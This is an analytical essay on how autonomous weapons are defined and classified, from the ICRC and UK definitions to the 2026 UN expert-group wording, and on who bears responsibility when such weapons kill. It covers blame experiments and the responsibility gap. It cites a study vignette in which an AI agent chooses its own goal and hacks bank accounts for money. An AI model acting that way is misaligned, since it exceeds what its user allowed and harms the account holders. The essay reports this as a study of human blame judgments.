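The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) judges a weapon's autonomy by its "critical functions", selecting and attacking targets. Take-off and navigation don't count, so an aircraft that flies itself but fires only when an operator presses a button is not an autonomous weapon. In its 2021 position, the ICRC added that an autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect a match with a "target profile", a general description such as a certain shape, heat signature or speed. The user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

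The Red Cross and American definitions cover much the same weapons, but the idea of a target profile is a useful addition. It identifies the part of the decision that people made in advance, which is what a target looks like, even if nobody decided to attack a particular target.

In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence set a far more demanding test, defining an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would presumably have to understand that blocking a bridge might achieve the purpose of an order to "stop the convoy". A weapon could choose and attack targets for a week without passing this test, which measures ability and is closer to Hellström's autonomous power than to operator independence.

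The same document stated that Britain did not possess fully autonomous weapons and had no intention of developing them. This was almost certainly true under the British definition. But the Royal Navy had Phalanx guns, which select and engage targets without an operator once the crew has switched them to automatic, so Britain had autonomous weapons in the American sense. Lundgren and Wood think the definition's political purpose was to let Britain reject autonomous weapons as it defined them. The definition did have that effect, but its wording alone cannot establish the motive. A 2022 document replaced the definition with a somewhat less strict one and limited the denial to armed autonomous aircraft.

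### The UN characterisation of September 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years. On 4 September 2026, their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems adopted a report by consensus. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the report's description of these systems. The description covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

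Under that last phrase, a weapon can qualify however much its makers decided beforehand, because a programmer who wrote the rule for recognising a tank is not operating the weapon when it attacks one. Two weapons that choose their own targets are therefore in the same class even if engineers wrote every rule in one and the other learned to recognise targets from photographs.

The position of commanders is less clear. Suppose software flies a drone and proposes targets, and a commander approves each strike by radio. The commander has intervened, but one could argue they were not "operating the system". An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), referred to intervention by a human operator "in the execution of these tasks", which better describes approving a strike. That draft also said that a weapon still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

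The experts were still working on the wording in the last week. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists further suggestions from the Chair, dated 31 August, on this paragraph. The ICRC (2026) had called the July draft of the paragraph "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it or reduce its scope, because all the later provisions depend on it.

A late change to the wording on which equipment belongs to the weapon replaced "integrated" or "functionally integrated" with "operating together". The Chair told delegates that the new phrase had the same meaning and avoided terms that they might understand differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, because parts can operate together in a much looser arrangement than the old wording suggested. Sari's example is a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data,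 so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but it is less clear whether the two are "operating together".

Lundgren and Wood object to the reference to loss of life. Many weapons that attack only equipment can also kill, for instance when debris from a missile falls on a town, so they think the word "lethal" excludes very little. They prefer to distinguish weapons by whether their makers designed them to kill people. This test would be narrower, but a state could avoid the rules by declaring a different purpose for the design.

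States also disagreed about what people must do with these weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states at the group's March session pressed for binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

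The experts had agreed on elements of an international instrument but not on whether it would be binding, and the treaty's review conference in November 2026 did not settle the question. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the 128 parties could not authorise treaty negotiations because every decision needed consensus and the United States, Russia and other military powers were opposed. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

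The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", conference president Julien Thöni explained in The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expects the work to distinguish weapons the law forbids from those it allows but can regulate. The September wording is therefore an agreed starting point, and no treaty obligation depends on it.

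### Who chose the target

All these definitions depend on who selects a target, which is easier to establish if the reviewer divides an attack into steps. Lundgren and Wood recommend a military model with six:

1. **Find:** notice something that might be a target.
2. **Fix:** establish what and where it is.
3. **Track:** keep following it.
4. **Target:** decide to attack it, and with what.
5. **Engage:** carry out the attack.
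6. **Assess:** check the result.

They are much less troubled by a machine that tracks a target a person has identified than by one that finds a target for a person to track. In the second case, the person may never learn what else the machine detected but did not report.

**Phalanx** is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it searches for approaching objects, compares their movements with limits that people set beforehand, then follows the most threatening one and fires. Its radar tracks the target and the gun's bullets, so it can correct its aim and judge when to stop. Navies allow automatic firing because a missile that appears six kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second would arrive in 20 seconds. The crew decides when to switch on automatic mode and can stop the gun, but nobody chooses which missile it fires at.

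Phalanx is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the American directive, and its normal use fits the exemption for defending crewed ships against equipment. It probably also meets the UN description, which depends on what a weapon can do, even though the missiles Phalanx fires at have nobody on board. During an exercise in 1996, a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, though both crew members survived.

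**The SGR-1** is a machine gun with daylight and infrared cameras that a South Korean company developed to guard the border with North Korea. It detects people, tracks them and can demand a password. In its manual mode, an operator decides whether to shoot. Hellström describes an automatic mode in which the gun itself fires on an intruder. However, a spokesman for the manufacturer told the newspaper Stars and Stripes in 2010 that the guns could not fire automatically.

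The gun's class depends on how this disagreement is resolved. If an operator must approve every shot, the SGR-1 would be semi-autonomous under the American rules. If it has an automatic mode that its owners intend to use, it would be autonomous even if guards normally left it in manual. It would then need the senior review, because the exemption for defending bases covers only weapons that fire at equipment. The SGR-1 and Phalanx are close together on Hellström's chart, but this rule treats them differently because they shoot at different kinds of targets.

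**A cruise missile** such as the Tomahawk usually flies to a target that planners chose before launch. They also set its route and load the terrain data and images it uses to navigate. The missile may fly for more than an hour without help, which gives it high operator independence in navigation. But it does not select its target, so it is semi-autonomous under the American test and falls outside the UN description. If a school bus stops beside the target ten minutes after launch, the missile cannot call off the strike on its own.

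**A remotely flown drone** leaves nearly every decision to people at the time of the attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a typical strike in Ukraine with a drone that its pilot steers by camera. The team includes a pilot for each drone, someone who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides on the attack. It takes three to six people to hit one target. If the pilot steers the drone into the target by hand, the directive arguably doesn't apply, because the drone is a munition that an operator guides.

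The weak point of this arrangement is the radio link, which jamming can cut just before impact. One remedy is to let the operator mark a target on the screen and have the drone fly the last stretch to it by itself. Such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person still chose the target.

**The V2U**, a Russian attack drone, uses AI to search for targets and select them, Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in 2025. If so, people choose the search area and the kinds of object the software should recognise, but the drone chooses in flight which particular vehicle to hit. It would count as autonomous under both the American and the UN wording.

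The evidence about the V2U is limited. Ukraine's account comes from one side in the war. CSIS calls the drone "fully autonomous" but also says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, and it does not explain how the drone picks its targets. A reviewer would need to know whether the software finds targets freely or only recognises a target that an operator described before launch.

The table shows who carries out each step in an ordinary attack.

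| Weapon | Find | Fix | Track | Target | Engage | Assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| SGR-1, manual mode | Machine | Both | Machine | Person | Machine, on command | Person |
| SGR-1, reported automatic mode | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Cruise missile | Person | Person | Not needed for a fixed target | Person | Machine | Person |
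| Remotely flown drone | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Drone that homes on a marked target | Person | Person | Machine | Person | Machine | Person |
| V2U, as Ukraine describes it | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person, if anyone |

A count of the machine's steps would not give the right class. The manual SGR-1 does more of the work than the cruise missile, yet both are semi-autonomous because a person decides what to attack. The timing of that decision and the matters that people fixed in advance also differ:

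| Weapon | Who chose the particular target, and when | What people fixed in advance | Class under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | The gun, seconds before firing | The movements that count as a threat | Autonomous, operator-supervised, normally exempt from senior review |
| SGR-1, manual mode | The operator, after the gun detected someone | The guarded zone and how to recognise a person | Semi-autonomous if it has no automatic mode |
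| SGR-1, reported automatic mode | The gun, after detecting someone | The guarded zone, how to recognise a person, and when to fire | Autonomous, senior review |
| Cruise missile | Planners, before launch | The target, the route and the stored pictures | Semi-autonomous |
| Remotely flown drone | The commander, during the flight | Very little | Arguably outside the directive |
| Drone that homes on a marked target | The operator, shortly before impact | How to keep following the marked object | Semi-autonomous |
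| V2U, as Ukraine describes it | The drone, during the flight | The search area and the kinds of target | Autonomous, senior review |

None of these weapons clearly passes Britain's 2017 test. Even the V2U, as Ukraine describes it, needs to recognise certain objects but not to understand why its commander wants to destroy them.

### When several machines share the steps

The six steps can be split among several machines. For example, a reconnaissance drone might find a rocket launcher, a program might assign it to the nearest gun, and the gun might fire at the coordinates it receives. The drone does not attack, the program has no weapon, and the gun does not select the target. A reviewer who examined each machine separately could conclude that none was an autonomous weapon, even though no person took part in the attack.

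CSIS argues that people still apply the American definition of an autonomous weapon to the drone or missile and overlook the software that commands it. It wants the directive to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets, whether the agent is inside a munition or is a program that directs one. Its main example is Delta, the Ukrainian software that combines information from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports. CSIS does not consider Delta an autonomous weapon, because people still decide whether to attack, but it expects that such software will eventually make those decisions.

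The UN wording could already cover the drone, the program and the gun, since they are "operating together". Sari shows in EJIL: Talk! that wording this broad might require a state to carry out an Article 36 review of equipment that is not a weapon by itself. Because the description refers to what the parts are capable of, a sensor might belong to a weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. In a network, the machine that detects a target, the one that confirms it and the one that fires may also change from one attack to the next, so it is not always possible to determine the boundaries of the weapon in advance.

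A reviewer could limit the problem by starting from the decision to attack and working outwards. The program that assigned the launcher to the gun would clearly belong to the weapon, and so would the drone whose images it relied on. A weather station that slightly improved the gun's aim would not, because the same attack would have happened without it.

### How many weapons cross the threshold

The best-known count of autonomous weapons comes from *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Their dataset covered 381 weapons and unmanned military systems. They identified 49 deployed weapons that could detect and attack possible targets without human intervention. Most of these defended ships, bases or vehicles. The exceptions were certain loitering munitions,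 which circle over an area until they find something to attack.

More recently, CSIS reported that Ukraine alone fields about 400 types of drone, more than all the systems in SIPRI's dataset, and that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war. It does not estimate how many of them can select their own targets, so its figures are not comparable with SIPRI's. US law requires the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but those reports cover only American weapons.

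A new survey would also have to record software versions and check which functions each army allows its soldiers to use. SIPRI could list weapon models because a model's abilities changed slowly, but a software update can now give thousands of existing drones the ability to pick their own targets. The total would depend heavily on the definition, and might still be zero under the British test of 2017.

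### The dispute over demanding definitions

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared official definitions in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) and proposed their own. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can, at a minimum, "change its own internal states to achieve a given goal" in a changing environment without another agent's direct intervention. It "may also" be able to change its own transition rules, which determine how it moves from one state to the next. Its users deploy it to exert physical force, and it can identify, select or attack a target without another agent's intervention.

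Taddeo and Blanchard had good reasons for wanting more than the American test, whose words "select and engage" cover a device with one trigger as well as a drone that searches a city. They wanted to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones and to separate autonomy from human control. On their definition, a weapon can be autonomous while a person supervises it, so a state cannot avoid the label by giving the operator a stop button. They also wanted a definition that both supporters and opponents of these weapons could use.

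Lundgren and Wood reply that the definition excludes too much. An attack on a computer network or a navigation signal may involve neither physical force nor a physical target. Under it, a drone with missiles would also stop being an autonomous weapon whenever its commander sent it only to take pictures, and become one again if the mission changed halfway. They also object to the word "agent", which they think implies an ability to take responsibility that only machines in science fiction have. That objection is weaker, because computer scientists have used the word for things as simple as a thermostat.

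Their most serious objection is legal. A weapon that altered its own behaviour after deployment might behave in untested ways, so a state could not properly review it under Article 36. It might also breach Article 51 of the same protocol, because its effects could be impossible to direct or limit. If every autonomous weapon had this ability by definition, anyone who accepted the definition would have to support a complete ban. Lundgren and Wood conclude that the definition is not neutral, although it was intended to be.

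The definition's breadth depends on what it means for a weapon to change its internal states. In an ordinary sense, Phalanx does so every time it updates its estimate of a missile's position, and a cruise missile does so when it corrects its course. Navies have tested and used both for decades, so this ability cannot make a weapon unlawful. On this reading, the definition is not especially demanding either. Its wording is "identify, select or attack", whereas the American test's is "select and engage", so it would arguably include the cruise missile, which attacks on its own but does not select targets.

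The legal objection is much stronger against weapons that change their transition rules, for instance by learning in use. But Taddeo and Blanchard say only that an autonomous weapon "may" have this ability. Lundgren and Wood have a better case when they point to Taddeo and Blanchard's later papers, whose criticisms of autonomous weapons assume continuous learning. A reader could wrongly conclude that those criticisms also apply to weapons that meet the definition but don't learn.

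The objection may not apply even to every weapon that learns. A gun that learned to compensate for barrel wear, within limits its makers had tested, would change its own rules but not the kinds of target it attacks. Reviewers could test the limits instead of every adjustment. A drone that changed how it identifies enemy vehicles while a war was under way would be much harder to review.

The clause about transition rules is also the only part of these definitions that directly concerns maker independence. It lets a reviewer distinguish a weapon whose makers fixed its target profile from one that can revise the profile itself. Lundgren and Wood accept that this distinction matters and think it would help states ban learning weapons in advance, but they object to making it part of the general meaning of "autonomous weapon".

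They propose a broad base definition to which people can add terms for a particular purpose. The base covers machine-based weapon systems that, if working properly, can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input". "Machine-based" excludes military dogs, which also pick and attack targets without further orders. The added terms might specify which of the six steps the machine performs, whether it targets people or equipment, and whether it learns in use. Phalanx would be classified as an anti-equipment weapon that performs all six steps, and the automatic SGR-1 as an anti-personnel weapon that performs five.

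These descriptions give a reviewer more information than the single word "autonomous", and they resemble the distinctions that the American exemptions already make. But one optional term is the weapon's "level" of autonomy, and Lundgren and Wood leave the user to supply a scale. States would also have to agree on which terms a treaty needs. A government that wanted to protect a particular weapon could argue for terms that excluded it, much as Britain's choice of definition did in 2017.

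## What the score says about who is responsible

Hellström predicts that people will be more inclined to hold a machine responsible as its autonomous power rises, but he says this inclination does not mean they are justified in doing so. Experiments can test the prediction, but whether the blame is fair depends on what a person or machine must be like to deserve it.

### Why autonomous power might attract blame

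Hellström treats moral responsibility as a quality that observers assign to others, in varying degrees, according to their norms. This lets him leave open whether a robot could truly be responsible. People already assign responsibility to some things that are not alive, such as companies, which they sue and accuse of immoral behaviour.

Hellström expects autonomous power to predict blame better than independence alone. He reasons that when people judge each other, they consider how much a person could affect the outcome and how far that effect came from the person's own decision. Autonomous power covers both, because it includes the actions a machine can perform and the decisions behind them. He thinks most people would assign no responsibility to a cruise missile, but they might judge differently if the missile talked to its commander in flight and suggested new target coordinates based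 on what it had observed on the ground.

Factors other than autonomous power also affect blame. Hellström cites experiments in which people kept more responsibility for their own work when their robot co-workers looked less human, and blamed robots less when the robots explained their behaviour. A fair test of his prediction would have to vary a machine's autonomous power while keeping its appearance and explanations the same.

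### Experiments on who gets the blame

Hellström supports his prediction with older experiments on computers and robots. Friedman and Millett (1995) asked people about computer errors that gave patients too much radiation or rejected qualified job applicants, and 21 per cent held the computer morally responsible. This shows that some people will blame a computer, but not whether they would blame a more capable one more.

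Kim and Hinds (2006) compared two levels of autonomy by asking people about errors made by a mobile delivery robot. In one version, the robot asked a person for confirmation during one phase of the job. In the other, it decided by itself whether to continue, and people blamed it more. The versions differed in how independent the robot was of its operator, so the result does not establish Hellström's further belief that autonomous power matters more.

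*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports an experiment with three levels, which suggests that blame may stop rising. About 160 people each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI agent hacks bank accounts to get money. They then rated how much the agent and its user were each to blame, from 0 to 100.

| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
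|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the means | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the means | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose the goal and the means | 73 | 49 |

Blame for the AI rose sharply when it chose the means, but not when it also chose the goal. The scale still had room for a higher rating. In a companion experiment with the roles reversed, participants gave a rating of 94 to a person who decided to hack the accounts after an AI told that person to make money.

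Carro and Lagnado kept the agent's other abilities the same, so they mainly varied operator independence. This also changed how badly the user behaved, because a user who chose the means was ordering a crime, and that may explain some of the difference between the top row and the others. When they added a developer who had ignored or skipped security tests, ratings of the user fell but ratings of the AI hardly changed.

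In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) surveyed 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. They adapted a case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow's article *Killer Robots* (2007), in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants read about a human pilot and others about an AI pilot.

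Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, but their average rating for the AI was still above the midpoint of the scale. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human. The average responsibility of general and pilot together was about the same in both versions, so people seem to have shifted some responsibility from the pilot to the general. The study compared an AI with a human, so it doesn't show how people would compare a more autonomous weapon with a less autonomous one.

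Studies of vehicles have the same limitation, and their results conflict. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident. In another, people judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it, and put more blame on the automation and its designers.

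Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants considered a harmful mistake made by a two-member team at a bank, and could not tell which member had caused it. They gave a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, if the teammate was an AI than if it was another human. The participants' belief that the AI had less autonomy statistically accounted for the effect. This fits Hellström's prediction, but the researchers measured this belief and did not vary it, so something else could have influenced both the belief and the blame.

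People can also be wrong about how autonomous a machine is. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game of finding objects. Every player found at least the seven items needed to win, but Robovie insisted they had found only five. 65 per cent of the players held Robovie at least partly accountable. The experimenters were controlling it from out of sight, but 71 per cent of the players thought it was acting by itself. A correct score for operator independence would have been close to zero, and it would have been a poor guide to how much the players blamed Robovie.

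Evidence about makers is more limited. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) tested the hypothesis that blame depends mainly on whether people believe that programming constrains an AI system's behaviour. The results did not support this, although participants who mentioned the developer or user when explaining their judgement blamed the machine less. The experiment varied the system's fairness, harmfulness and explanations, but not how much its developers had specified.

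None of these experiments tests autonomous power, because none varied actions, interactions and decisions. A suitable test could describe eight versions of a sentry gun, one for each combination of few or many actions, simple or detailed sensing, and simple or complex decisions. The victim, the harm and the operator's role would have to stay the same in all eight. Researchers could add eight more versions in which an operator approves every shot, to find out whether autonomous power matters more than independence.

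In court, blame that people would put on a machine has to go to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about harm from generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI system. The jurors then learned that the system was not a legal person and divided the fault again. Depending on the method of calculation, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the AI's user in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare levels of autonomy, but their result shows that blaming a machine can cost the victim money.

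### The responsibility gap

Arguments about fair blame usually start with who had control. A driver who has the car checked regularly is not to blame if a wheel suddenly comes off. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn in use can leave their makers and users blameless too, because neither can fully control or predict what the machines will do. Since it also makes little sense to blame the machine, nobody can fairly be blamed. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

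One of Matthias's examples, which Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) repeat in *Lethal Military Robots*, is a program that learns to identify lung cancer cells in microscope images. If it begins to miss one kind of tumour because of images it has seen since its release, the programmers did not write the rule that failed, and the doctors could not inspect it. If its rules had been fixed, the programmers would have chosen the faulty one, however long the program had run without an operator. Matthias's responsibility gap therefore depends on maker independence, especially on learning in use.

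Sparrow uses the case of the surrendering soldiers to argue that armies should not deploy such weapons. In his version, the weapon attacks deliberately and for its own reasons. He considers who could be held responsible for the war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns may make choices its programmers could neither control nor predict. The commander gave the weapon its orders, but those orders did not determine whom it attacked. The weapon cannot be held responsible because, in Sparrow's view, responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires the ability to suffer.

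Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for their commanders to control them but do not understand enough to be fully responsible. He also holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for each death. An army that used these weapons would wrong either the victims, by leaving nobody responsible, or an officer, by punishing that officer for something he or she could not control.

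This argument does not cover every weapon that works without an operator. Sparrow thinks existing weapons of this kind resemble long-range artillery, whose users accept responsibility for shells that land off target. But he objects to anti-personnel mines partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. A mine has very little autonomous power, so a low score does not guarantee that anyone has accepted responsibility for the victims.

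### Whether a learning machine could deserve blame

Hellström agrees that learning makes it harder to blame developers and users, but he thinks it also makes it more reasonable to blame the robot. If a robot changes its behaviour in response to praise and blame, punishing it might achieve something. He suggests such a robot might even meet Aristotle's standard for a responsible agent, which is to deserve praise or blame for what it does.

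The Gradient's essay similarly proposes that engineers give military robots "machine guilt", an internal state that records that an action was wrong and how wrong it was, and then changes how the robot rates similar actions. Criticism from people would trigger this state, and the robot would not need to feel pain.

Both proposals give a reason to correct a machine, but correcting a machine is different from judging that it deserves blame. Giving a robot vacuum a lower reward for hitting a table leg may change its behaviour, but few people would say it deserved the lower reward. Sparrow would add that a robot without feelings cannot suffer, so lowering its reward would not punish it.

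Hakli and Mäkelä object that autonomy in the engineers' sense is the wrong kind for moral responsibility, which typically also requires the ability to choose one's goals and act freely. A high score on any of the engineering measures would not show that a machine has this ability. They also give a reason to doubt Hellström's comparison with companies. The members of a group create it for their own purposes and keep control of it, so blaming the group separately would be unfair. They accept that this argument does not fully apply to robots, which can act without continuous control, and rely instead on the fact that engineers gave robots their basic aims.

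*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* proposes a test for machine designs. An investigator asks who supplied the machine's rules, then who supplied whatever supplied those rules, and so on. If every line of questions leads to people outside the machine, those people have all the responsibility. For a mousetrap, the first question leads to a person. A learning program takes one more question, because a person wrote the fixed program that changes its rules. By this test, a machine could have considerable maker independence and still deserve no blame.

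### Commanders, makers and shared responsibility

Royakkers and Olsthoorn argue that the commander normally remains responsible, even for a robot that learns, because someone still has to plan the operation, set the robot's limits and send it out. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders must take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent war crimes, which includes understanding the foreseeable effects of their weapons. Hellström notes that giving an order does not release a superior from responsibility for the results.

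Sparrow objects that some results are not foreseeable. Royakkers and Olsthoorn answer with a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens, in which a senior officer agrees in advance to take responsibility for whatever the robot does. If no officer is willing, the army should not use the robot. This agreement settles who will face punishment, but it may not settle who is guilty, since a person can agree to pay a friend's fines without having committed the offences.

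*The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the commander actually keeps enough control. Nothing would happen if the commander did not activate the weapon, and anyone who knows that it will act by itself can foresee that it may make mistakes. That is a good reason to blame a commander for taking an unreasonable risk, but a weaker reason to treat the commander as if he or she had chosen the victim.

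People who command robots seem to feel responsible. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* reports an experiment in which participants rated their responsibility at 82 per cent when they gave orders to a robot, 81 per cent when they gave orders to a human, and 56 per cent when they only passed on someone else's orders.

Makers remain responsible in some cases where the commander has done nothing wrong. In 2007 a robotic gun malfunctioned in South Africa, killing nine soldiers and injuring fourteen. Royakkers and Olsthoorn favour making developers legally liable for malfunctions, because developers know the technology best and can do most to prevent harm. They add that designers limit what a learning robot can do, so its behaviour is not random. But they concede that responsibility gaps cannot always be avoided.

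Hellström proposes instead that society as a whole accept responsibility, much as it does for traffic. Road deaths are predictable, but people rarely hold anyone responsible for the choice of a speed limit, because they think the benefits of traffic outweigh the harm. The comparison works best for people who share the benefits. Most people at risk on the roads also use them, but a civilian killed by another country's weapon has no say in its use and may gain nothing from it.

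Miller (2025) instead understands collective responsibility as responsibility that several people share for what they did together. On this view, politicians and commanders who knowingly deploy an unpredictable weapon are responsible for the harm it causes, and designers, manufacturers and operators who knew of the danger share that responsibility. Unlike Hellström's comparison with traffic, this version still leaves particular people to blame.

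### A sentry gun shoots a farmer

Suppose a sentry gun guards a strip of land along a border. When it detects a person, it plays a warning, waits, and fires if the person is still there. A farmer walks into the strip to look for a lost goat. After the warning the farmer needs six seconds to get out, but the gun waits only three.

A programmer chose the three-second wait for the gun with fixed rules. Suppose instead that the gun learns in use. The programmer set the wait at ten seconds and let the gun change it to between two and fifteen. Guards marked each encounter as a success or a failure, and after several smugglers had run across within ten seconds, the gun shortened its wait to three. On the day of the shooting, both guns behave the same way.

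The fixed gun and the learning gun have the same operator independence, because both can fire without a guard, but the learning gun has more maker independence. On the illustrative scale from 0 to 4, the fixed gun might score 2 for actions, 3 for interactions and 2 for decisions. The learning gun would score higher for decisions, perhaps 3, although no step on the scale describes a machine that learns but does not plan ahead.

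For the fixed gun, an investigator would start with the programmer who chose the three-second wait and the officer who approved it. The commander, who put the gun where farmers might walk and switched it to automatic, is also responsible unless the makers concealed how short the wait was.

Nobody chose the learning gun's three-second wait, but this leaves only a small gap in responsibility. The programmer allowed any wait down to two seconds and could have foreseen this one. The guards' marks shortened the wait, whether or not the guards knew this would happen. The commander left the learning switched on and could have ordered regular checks. Miller notes that an army can make such a weapon more predictable by preventing it from learning during a mission. If the army had done that here, an officer could have rejected the new wait before the gun used it.

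Responsibility would be harder to assign if a gun learned whom to shoot. It might learn from its own camera images which people were armed, and come to mistake a hoe on a farmer's shoulder for a rifle. Nobody could have foreseen that particular mistake from a list of permitted settings. Matthias's argument is strongest here, although the makers and the commander could still deserve blame for using a gun beside farmland when it could change how it identified targets.

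| | Fixed wait | Learned wait | Learned recognition of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the fatal rule | The programmer | The guards' marks, within the programmer's limits | The gun's own encounters |
| What the makers could foresee | This wait | This wait, as one of many | That some mistake was likely |
| The commander's decisions | Where to put the gun and when to use automatic mode | The same, and whether to allow learning | The same, and whether to allow learning |
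| Evidence to examine | The code and its approval | The guards' marks and each change to the wait | Saved images and earlier versions of the software |

A higher score for maker independence therefore changes which people an investigator should question and what they could have foreseen. The commander still decided to put an automatic gun near farmland, and the score does not show that the gun deserves blame. If Hellström's prediction is right, onlookers would still blame the learning guns more. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that onlookers could later shift some of this blame to the farmer for ignoring the warning.

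Giving a guard a stop button would lower the gun's operator independence, but it might not be fair to blame the guard. The guard would have three seconds to notice the farmer, recognise the mistake and press the button. Nguyen and colleagues mention Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the excessive responsibility people put on the nearest human operator. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, warns that restricting an overseer's choices can improve safety and accuracy while undermining their moral responsibility.

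Poor records could create a gap in responsibility even in the simpler case of the learned wait. If the army kept no record of the guards' marks or the changes to the wait, investigators could not establish why the wait had fallen to three seconds or who should have noticed. The army could prevent this by keeping a log, without making the gun any less autonomous.
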